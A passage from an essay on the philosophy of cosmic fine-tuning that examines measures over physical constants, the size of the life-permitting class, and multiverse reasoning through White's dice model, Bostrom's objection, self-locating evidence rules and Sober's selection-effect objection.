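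They disagree mainly about how to compare those limits with the range of possible values. The radio comparison leaves out the length of the dial. An AM station takes up about one part in a hundred of its own frequency, which is roughly 1% of the AM band on a logarithmic scale. The strength of electromagnetism can vary over four powers of ten and still permit life. If it could have varied over a hundred powers of ten, the life-permitting part would be 4% of the dial, which isn't much easier to hit than the radio station.

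Adams estimates that a logarithmic measure would typically give each constant a 1% to 10% chance of permitting life, and says that this would largely remove the problem. It would for any single constant, but the chances of independent constants multiply. For ten such constants, the chance that all of them would permit life would be between one in 10²⁰ and one in 10¹⁰. On this measure, the life-permitting class is far larger than Barnes calculates, but it could still be very small.

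Adams has some evidence for the logarithmic measure, since the masses of the six quarks and the main energy scales of physics are both spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. He also argues that the uniform measure makes our universe so improbable that we should perhaps doubt the measure. Colyvan and colleagues say much the same about any distribution that makes life improbable. Doubting a measure for this reason is a legitimate use of likelihood ratios, because a different measure is a rival hypothesis. But a measure invented to put nearly all its probability on life would have a negligible prior, like the hypothesis that somebody was aiming at one exact number on a safe's dial.

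Recent work has not settled the size of the class. *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) concludes that physicists can't yet calculate how improbable a life-permitting universe is, but that it would be premature to deny fine-tuning altogether. *Why w ≠ −1?* (2025) shows how much such calculations can depend on their assumptions. It combines a negative cosmological constant with a hypothetical, very light particle called an axion, and derives upper and lower limits on the axion's mass from the existence of observers. The lower limit disappears if the cosmological constant can also take any positive value and the measure is uniform in the logarithm of the axion's mass.

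### Changing several constants together

Physicists often estimate a life-permitting range by changing one constant and holding the rest fixed. Changing others too can make the range much wider. For example, the limit on the cosmological constant depends on how uneven matter was in the early universe, because denser clumps can form galaxies before the expansion pulls matter apart. Adams reports that the limit rises with the cube of this unevenness. The unevenness could be up to a thousand times greater, which would raise the limit by a factor of a billion. More ordinary matter per particle of light would raise it further. In the most extreme case, the constant could be about 4 × 10²² times its observed value.

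On a uniform scale that ends at the Planck density, this hardly matters, because the limit is still only about 4 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the maximum. Barnes's more permissive limit already allows for it. On a logarithmic scale it matters much more, because the life-permitting range grows by about 20 of the scale's 120 powers of ten.

The life-permitting class can be small even when each constant can take a wide range of values. Suppose two constants can each lie anywhere between zero and 10,000, and life requires them to differ by less than 0.1. Either constant could have any value in that range, as long as the other nearly matched it. But the matching pairs form a thin diagonal strip that covers only about 0.002% of the square of possible pairs, the same share as for our single invented constant with a uniform measure.

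Claims about the same constant can also differ greatly depending on what we hold fixed. Fumagalli quotes an estimate by the philosopher Robin Collins that changing the strength of gravity by one part in 10⁶⁰ would have made the universe expand or collapse too quickly for life. Adams finds that stars would still work if gravity were about a million times stronger. Collins's figure reflects a delicate balance between the early universe's density and its expansion. Adams allows that balance to be restored, and notes that *inflation*, a hypothetical burst of rapid early expansion, might produce it automatically.

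The constants may be unable to vary independently. If a deeper theory linked two of them, possible universes would lie along a curve through the square of possible pairs. The curve might run mostly through the life-permitting region or miss most of it, so we can't assume that a deeper theory would make life more probable.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) asks whether we should expect a life-permitting class to have any members. Life as we know it places many requirements on very few adjustable constants. Using Thomas Cover's formulas for the probability that random constraints are compatible, the paper finds that a typical system with so many requirements and so few constants has no solution. In a simple case, each constraint rules out half the directions in a space with one dimension per constant. With five constants and 20 random constraints, the chance that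 any direction satisfies them all is about 1%.

This result makes the form of the laws look more remarkable than the values of their constants. It also replaces the problem of choosing a measure over constants with that of choosing a measure over sets of constraints. Nobody knows whether real physical requirements resemble random ones, and the constraints are specific to our own form of life.

### Life we haven't thought of

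Unknown forms of life could make the life-permitting class larger than the estimates suggest. In *Defending The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning*, Stenger (2012) accepts that small changes to the constants would have prevented life exactly like ours. But he argues that some form of life could have evolved over a range of values that isn't infinitesimal.

Adams partly allows for this by looking for stars, planets and complex nuclei rather than a particular kind of observer. Some apparently strict limits then disappear. For example, if stars had to make carbon the way ours do, the strength of the force that binds nuclei could vary by only about 2%. But a small change would make a form of beryllium stable, and stars could then make carbon by another route. Water may not be essential either, since ammonia might serve as a solvent. Adams still leaves out creatures such as the astronomer Fred Hoyle's Black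 Cloud, a fictional intelligent cloud of interstellar gas that doesn't need a planet.

Limits that come from carbon chemistry are less secure, because we have only one example of life. The limit on the cosmological constant is much more secure, because raising the probability of a life-permitting value from 10⁻⁹⁰ to 1% on the uniform measure would require life to arise in universes that flew apart or collapsed in far less than a second.

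We can also overestimate the size of the class because we don't know everything life requires. *A Mini Review of some Dark Matter/BSM Physics and a Bit More* (2025) points out that some features we think are essential for life may not be, while others may be crucial without our knowing it. A universe with working stars and planets could still lack something that intelligent life needs.

Adams also notes that most researchers start from our universe and change the constants until something fails, so they could miss distant "islands" where life is possible. John Leslie thinks such islands wouldn't matter. He says that if a bullet hits a lone fly in a large empty area of wall, we can suspect a marksman even if flies cover the rest of the wall. Colyvan and colleagues reply that he has no principled way to decide how large the local area is.

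The likelihood ratio shows when Leslie is right. Suppose a wall has a million squares. The 10,000 squares around the bullet hole contain one fly between them, and every other square has its own fly. A random bullet had one chance in a million of hitting the lone fly. A marksman who would have been happy to hit any fly had one chance in 990,001, so the ratio favours the marksman by only about 1.01. If we know that both shots had to land in the local area, the ratio is 10,000. Leslie's argument therefore needs a reason to think that the bullet could only have landed nearby, or that the marksman preferred this fly. Similarly, if life-permitting regions covered a tenth of all parameter sets, the ratio would favour a designer who wanted life of any kind over chance by only 10 to 1, however small our own region was.

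Barnes doubts that such islands are common. Physicists have explored universes with laws quite different from ours, including some with repulsive gravity or without quantum mechanics, and he knows of none that would permit life without fine-tuning. This is some evidence for his view, but the universes explored are mostly simple variations on familiar physics. Nobody can yet reliably work out whether an unfamiliar set of laws would eventually produce life.

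## How precisely to state the evidence of a life-permitting universe

Anyone who argues from the smallness of the life-permitting class needs to state exactly what we have observed. We could list our universe's constants to the last known digit, say only that they permit life, or say, more vaguely, that some universe has constants that permit life.

The statement "our universe permits life" leaves out the exact values of the constants. This does no harm as long as the rival to chance divides its probability among the life-permitting sets of constants in the same proportions as chance does. The statement "some universe permits life" also leaves out which universe it is. If there is only one universe, the two statements are equivalent, so this second omission can't affect a comparison between chance and a designer who made only our universe. But it greatly affects the assessment of the *multiverse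 hypothesis*, that there are a great many universes with different constants.

### White's many-sided dice

The philosopher Roger White measured this difference with a simple model in 2000. A universe can have any of n equally likely configurations of constants and initial conditions, and only one of them permits life. There are m universes, and each gets its configuration independently of the others, like the roll of an n-sided die. The chance that one universe fails to permit life is 1 − 1/n, so the chance that at least one of the m universes permits it is

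1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ

If n is 1,000 and there are 5,000 universes, this comes to about 0.993. With a single universe it is 0.001. The statement "some universe permits life" is therefore about 993 times as probable with 5,000 universes as with one. Someone who first gave the 5,000 universes a probability of 1 in 100 should now think them about ten times as probable as a single universe.

"This universe permits life" has a probability of 1/1,000 in both cases, because the other universes' dice don't affect ours. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the person should still assign a probability of 1/100 to there being 5,000 universes.

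The detail that we dropped, that our own universe permits life, cancels the whole effect. Suppose we know that some universe permits life. If there is only one universe, it must be ours. If there are 5,000, the probability that ours permits life is 0.001/0.993, or about one in 993. Learning that ours does therefore favours a single universe by 993 to 1.

White insists on the more specific statement because of the *requirement of total evidence*, the rule that we generally can't set aside something specific we know and reason from a weaker statement it implies. Suppose you feel sick, and someone suggests this is evidence that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that somebody in the room feels sick. But you know that the sick person is you, and Adam's drinking doesn't make you ill. White concludes that the fine-tuning of our universe gives us no reason to believe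 in other universes.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

White was developing an argument that the philosopher Ian Hacking published in 1987. A gambler walks into a room, sees two dice land on double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that night. In a hundred rolls, the chance of at least one double six is about 94%. But the chance that *this* roll would be a double six was 1 in 36, however many rolls came before it. Hacking called the mistake the *inverse gambler's fallacy*, after the more familiar gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad rolls makes a good one more likely.

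Hacking accused only some multiverse theories of this fallacy. He targeted the physicist John Wheeler's idea of a universe that repeatedly collapses and rebounds with new constants. He exempted theories in which every possible universe exists, because a universe like ours then has to exist. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* points out that this distinction is odd, since enough rebounds would make a universe like ours almost certain too. White's version of the argument applies to both kinds of theory.

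In 1988, three authors independently replied to Hacking that the gambler could have walked in on any roll, whereas nobody can observe a universe that doesn't permit life. This is an *observation selection effect*, a limit on what we can observe set by the conditions we need to exist or to look. One of the three, P. J. McGrath, imagined that Jane falls asleep before an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once. Someone will wake her only if at least one player rolls a double six. When she wakes, she can reasonably infer that there were many players, because she was about 34 times as likely to be woken if there were a hundred players as if there were only one.

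White replies that McGrath's story assumes too much. If we exist, some universe must permit life. But McGrath also assumes that *any* double six would have woken Jane. For us, that would mean we were bound to exist as long as some universe permitted life, as if we had been disembodied spirits searching for a universe to live in. White therefore gives each sleeper her own partner, and only that partner's double six can wake her. Jane then has one chance in 36 of waking, however many other sleepers there are, so she learns nothing about their number from waking.

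Some people object that Jane exists before anyone rolls the dice, whereas we didn't exist before our universe. In *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Goff changes the story to meet this objection. Jane discovers that she was conceived by IVF and that her doctor rolled dice and fertilized the egg only because they showed a double six. She would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors had rolled dice for other eggs. She could reasonably infer many rolls if her own doctor could have rolled repeatedly for the same egg, but multiverse theories don't give one universe repeated chances to have life-permitting constants.

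Goff's story makes White's argument harder to dismiss, though Jane's situation still differs from ours in one way. Just as many other people would have existed if her doctor had rolled a three and a four, whereas a lone universe with the wrong constants would have contained nobody.

### Bostrom's symmetry objection

Bostrom argues that White's position treats universes unequally for no good reason. White accepts that "some universe permits life" would support the multiverse if it were all we knew, but says that the support disappears when we add that the universe is ours. So learning that it is ours must count against the multiverse. Learning that it was some other universe would then have to count in the multiverse's favour, because the multiverse's probability before we learn which universe it is must be a weighted average of its probabilities in the two cases. Bostrom sees nothing about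 our universe that could justify this difference, since we live in it only because it permits life.

White's model does contain a reason for the unequal treatment, though. It assumes that our universe exists whether there is one universe or 5,000, so if some *other* universe permitted life, there would have to be at least two. The unequal treatment is therefore correct if our universe was guaranteed to exist. But we picked out our universe by finding ourselves in it, and it is hard to see why it, of all possible universes, should have been the one that existed if there was only one.

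Suppose instead that our universe was no more certain to exist than any other. Then it is 5,000 times as likely to exist if there are 5,000 universes as if there is one. That seems to make evidence for a multiverse far too easy to get, because the values of the physical constants would not matter. Bostrom notes that the existence of a universe containing only chaotic light would be equally good evidence.

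Bostrom avoids this result with a story about an angel who wants to know how many universes God has made. A messenger looks for a universe with observers and reports on the one he finds. With White's numbers, our universe is 5,000 times as likely to exist if there are 5,000 universes as if there is one. But about five of the 5,000 would have observers on average, so the messenger might have reported on a different one. If ours exists and has observers, he is certain to pick it when it is the only universe, but has a chance of just under 0.2 of picking it when there are 5,000. Multiplying 5,000 by this smaller chance gives 993, the same ratio as for "some universe permits life".

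On this view, the evidence stops favoring more universes once there are enough to make observers nearly certain. Going from one universe to 5,000 raises the probability of observers from 0.001 to 0.993, but going from 5,000 to 50,000 hardly raises it further. The story depends on a messenger who would have reported on any universe with observers, and White would say that this assumes what is in dispute.

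### Evidence about where you are

In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2022), Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell accept the requirement of total evidence but argue that White was too quick to say what our specific evidence supports. Suppose universes have labels on the outside, where their inhabitants can't see them. The chance that Universe One permits life is 1/n, however many universes there are. But that doesn't mean you should assign 1/n to "my universe permits life", because you don't know whether yours is Universe One. White later regretted using a name for our universe and restated the argument in the first person.

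Isaacs and colleagues therefore turn to theories of *self-locating evidence*, which is evidence about one's own place in the world. They compare three rules using three equally probable possibilities. In the first, there is only one person, in a black room; in the second, there is only one person, in a white room; and in the third, there are two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out the second possibility.

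Under *Compartmentalized Conditionalization*, it matters only whether a possibility contains anyone in your situation. Both remaining possibilities do, so each gets a probability of 1/2. *Self-Indication* weights each possibility by the number of people in your situation, so the possibility with three people, two of whom are in your situation, is twice as probable as the one with a single person. *Self-Sampling* weights each possibility by the proportion of its people who are in your situation. That proportion is 1 for the possibility with a single person and 2/3 for the one with three, so the first has a probability of 3/5 and the second 2/5.

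The table shows how strongly your evidence favours 5,000 universes over one, if no universe has more than one observer and a quarter of observers see what you see. The values come from putting White's numbers into the formulas that Isaacs and colleagues derive from these rules.

| Rule | If every universe has an observer | If one universe in 1,000 has an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 4 | about 2,850 |
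| Self-Indication | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Self-Sampling | 1 | about 993 |

All three rules favour the multiverse when life is rare, which contradicts White. But under Self-Indication, the rarity of life makes no difference. White had noticed this and objected that nobody defends fine-tuning arguments on such grounds. He also claimed that fine-tuning would *weaken* the case for a multiverse under this rule, since extra universes would then add fewer observers. Isaacs and colleagues show that it would not, because fine-tuning reduces the expected number of observers in a single universe by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 5,000.

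Each of the rules has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose you are one of three people, and a coin toss decides whether one of you sees a red light (heads) or two of you do (tails). If you see red, you should surely think tails twice as probable as heads. Compartmentalized Conditionalization leaves the two equally probable, because somebody sees red either way. It also turns almost any detailed experience into evidence for a multiverse. Reading one particular 410-page book of gibberish would raise the probability of a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ universes from one in a million to near certainty, since somebody is far more likely to read exactly that book if there are that many universes.

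Self-Indication favours worlds with many observers whatever we observe, but Self-Sampling has the opposite fault and can favour worlds with few. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a device will wipe out humanity in the year 2200, and that otherwise we will spread through space for a billion years. On Self-Sampling, you should be nearly certain that the device will go off, because people living as early as you make up a much larger share of everyone who ever lives if history is short.

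Since no rule is satisfactory, Isaacs and colleagues also prove two theorems that apply to any rule meeting certain conditions. If one universe has a probability p of containing observers, then the evidence raises the probability of any multiverse with fewer than 1/p universes relative to that of a single universe. The reason is easiest to see with two universes. The chance that exactly one of them has observers is 2p(1 − p), which is nearly twice p when p is small, and those observers can't tell from what they see whether an empty universe exists elsewhere.

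With White's numbers, 1/p is 1,000, so this theorem covers 999 universes but not 5,000. The other theorem covers any number but needs a further assumption, that our evidence wouldn't favour a single universe if every universe had life. This assumption can fail under Self-Sampling, for example if our universe has surprisingly few inhabitants. Both theorems also assume that the universes are independent of one another and that our evidence depends only on what happens inside our own. The universes wouldn't be independent if a God wanted life in at least one of them and didn't care which.

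Given the theorems, White's supporters need to say which condition they reject. Their best option may be to question the starting probabilities, which Isaacs and colleagues assign without even assuming that anyone exists.

### Taking this universe for granted

*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* takes this option. It follows Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust, who suggested in 2007 that White was treating the existence of our universe as already known. An argument from fine-tuning should then show that fine-tuning adds to whatever support the universe's mere existence gives a multiverse.

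The paper models this with two rooms. A separate coin toss decides whether each room exists, and each existing room contains a sleeper who wakes only if a roll of two dice is a double six. Before any evidence, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. You wake in one of the rooms, without knowing which. Under a rule that generalizes Self-Indication, "this room exists" raises the probability that both exist to 1/2, and adding "I am awake in it" leaves it at 1/2, so the improbable double six makes no difference, as White said.

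The paper also calculates that, under generalized versions of the other two rules, the fact that you are in exactly this situation slightly lowers the probability of two rooms, from 1/2 to 0.4965. If sleepers were certain to wake, the probability would fall to 1/3, which is also its value for someone who knows only that at least one room exists. The paper concludes that fine-tuning can at most make such a drop smaller.

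This is a good defence of White's claim about what fine-tuning adds to the existence of our universe, but it does less to show that we have no evidence for a multiverse. A person who uses all their evidence has to include the existence of the room, however they divide the support among the pieces of evidence. Under the last two rules, this person's final probability is 0.4965 if waking is rare and 1/3 if it is certain, so the rarity of waking affects the result.

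Goff denies that our universe's existence is evidence for a multiverse. He argues that infinitely many universes might have existed, so the probability that ours would be among the actual ones is infinitely small whether there is one universe or a vast finite number. This argument isn't convincing as it stands. With N possible universes, ours has a probability of 1/N of existing if there is one actual universe and 5,000/N if there are 5,000. Both probabilities shrink towards zero as N grows, but the second is always 5,000 times the first. Goff is more convincing when he distrusts any argument that would support a multiverse whatever our universe had been like.

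Goff's main opponents are philosophers who say that a universe with different constants wouldn't have been *our* universe. Rodney Holder argued this in 2002. If this is true, "our universe permits life" means no more than "our universe exists", and White can't treat our universe's existence as certain while holding that it had only a small chance of permitting life.

Goff tests this idea on *eternal inflation*, a theory that many physicists take seriously. In this theory, space as a whole keeps expanding extremely fast forever, but the rapid expansion stops in some regions, which become "bubble universes". If string theory is also true, random processes might give each bubble one of about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of particles and forces. Goff thinks it most natural to identify a bubble by the region of space it formed from, much as we identify a person by the egg and sperm they came from. The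 same region could have ended up with other constants, so, as White assumed, our bubble could have failed to permit life.

That is a reasonable answer to Holder, at least for this theory. It doesn't answer Isaacs and colleagues, whose rules never use the name of a particular universe and so don't depend on what makes a universe the one it is.

### The firing squad

White's argument applies only to the multiverse, but a more general objection applies to every rival to chance. The philosopher Elliott Sober, one of Dembski's critics, argued in the 2000s that since we exist, we were bound to observe constants that permit life. As Fumagalli summarizes the objection, the probability of this observation is the same whether or not the constants were due to chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however small the life-permitting class is.

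Selection effects can destroy evidence. In an example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, someone fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide and catches only fish longer than that. The catch is not evidence that there are no shorter fish, because the net would have let them through. The catch would have looked the same if half the fish had been tiny.

John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that Sober's argument goes too far. You stand in front of a row of expert marksmen, who all fire and all miss. If they had hit you, you wouldn't be there to think about it, but you clearly still have reason to suspect a plot to spare you. If there were ten marksmen, and each misses by accident once in a hundred shots, the chance that all ten missed by accident is 10⁻²⁰. If you had given a plot one chance in a million beforehand, the odds are now about a hundred trillion to one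 in favor of a plot. On Sober's reasoning, the misses would be no evidence of a plot, because you are alive and so were bound to find that the marksmen had missed, whatever they intended.

Jonathan Weisberg made a similar reply to Sober in 2005, arguing that Sober's view would forbid plainly correct inferences in everyday cases and that it rests on a confusion about what we should treat as background knowledge. We can illustrate the confusion with two statements. "If I observe anything after the shots, I will observe that I am alive" was true before anyone fired and favours neither hypothesis. "I am observing something after the shots" was almost certain to be true if there was a plot and almost certain to be false otherwise. Only the first statement describes the selection effect, but Sober's calculation also treats the second as background knowledge, which prevents it from counting as evidence.

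The fishing net illustrates the same distinction. If the pond contained hardly any fish longer than two inches, the net would probably have come up empty. A full net is therefore good evidence against that hypothesis, even though the net can catch only long fish. Similarly, if there is only one universe and the life-permitting class is tiny, the chance hypothesis implies that there would probably have been nobody to observe anything.

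Sober's supporters can point out that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have wondered what would happen, whereas nobody could have wondered whether the universe would permit life. Bostrom's example of a sleeper who wakes for the first time only if an automaton picks the shortest straw gives some reason to doubt that this difference matters.

We can also adapt Goff's IVF story. Suppose Jane wonders whether her doctor used dice loaded to land on a double six. She didn't exist before the roll, and she couldn't have observed any other result. Yet the double six was 36 times as probable with loaded dice as with fair ones, and it would be strange to tell her to ignore this. The three rules for self-locating evidence agree here, since none of them gives weight to possibilities without observers. Isaacs and colleagues defend this by arguing that you are less likely to observe anything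 if there are no observers.

So Sober's objection probably fails, although the cases without an earlier observer rest on weaker intuitions than the firing squad does.

### The narrow range as the new evidence

Fumagalli prefers to avoid the issue as Roberts does, by treating life as already known and the narrowness of the life-permitting range as the evidence. Our existence doesn't guarantee that the range is narrow, and physicists could have discovered that it was wide, so Sober's objection doesn't apply to this evidence. According to Fumagalli, Sober accepted in 2019 that observation selection effects don't undermine the finding that life requires a narrow range.

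Weisberg doubted this approach in 2010, even though he had rejected Sober's objection. He argued that if we already know that life exists, learning that it depends on fine-tuning gives us no further evidence about whether there is a designer, because a designer could just as well have chosen laws under which life arises easily. Fumagalli replies, citing a 2011 article by White, that this discovery widens the gap between how strongly we should expect life if chance is responsible and if it is not.

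The earlier calculation with loose and strict requirements for life showed that this can be true even if a designer does not prefer strict laws. Before the discovery, chance was believable mainly because the requirements might have been loose.

But the discovery that life's requirements are strict is evidence against chance only because we already knew that life exists. If chance set the constants, the existence of life made it very probable that the requirements were loose, but physicists found that they were strict. Someone who thought that the existence of life could tell us nothing would still have to consider loose and strict requirements equally likely, and would learn nothing about chance from finding out which is true. Treating life as known therefore doesn't mean ignoring it. The discovery can count against chance only if the existence of life counts against the combination of chance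 and strict requirements.

How much the discovery adds also depends on what we expected. As we saw with Juhl's argument, people who were already convinced that anything complex must have strict requirements learn almost nothing from it. For them, nearly all the evidence comes from the existence of life, and they can't avoid Sober's objection by restating the evidence.

Splitting the evidence in two also creates a risk of counting part of it twice. Juhl warned in 2007 against using the same facts first to make a rival to chance seem plausible and then to confirm it. If someone includes a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in the prior odds and then multiplies by it again, the posterior odds are 1,000 times too high. Fumagalli answers that supporters can use separate evidence for the two steps, such as findings about different constants. That works only if the findings are independent, but the life-permitting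 values of one constant often depend on the values of others.

Stating the evidence this way changes the source of surprise in the grouping argument. In Laplace's urn, we know from the start that only one ball in a million is white, and we are surprised when someone draws it. In the restated argument, as with Roberts's infrared bull's-eye, we already know that our universe belongs to the class, and we are surprised to learn how small the class is.

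Restating the evidence doesn't help settle the multiverse dispute. If we already knew only that *some* universe permits life, learning that life needs a narrow range favours many universes over one, because a single universe would probably have missed the range. If we already knew that *this* universe permits life, and we take its existence for granted as White does, learning about the narrow range doesn't favour many universes, because this universe was as unlikely to fall within it with 5,000 universes as with one.
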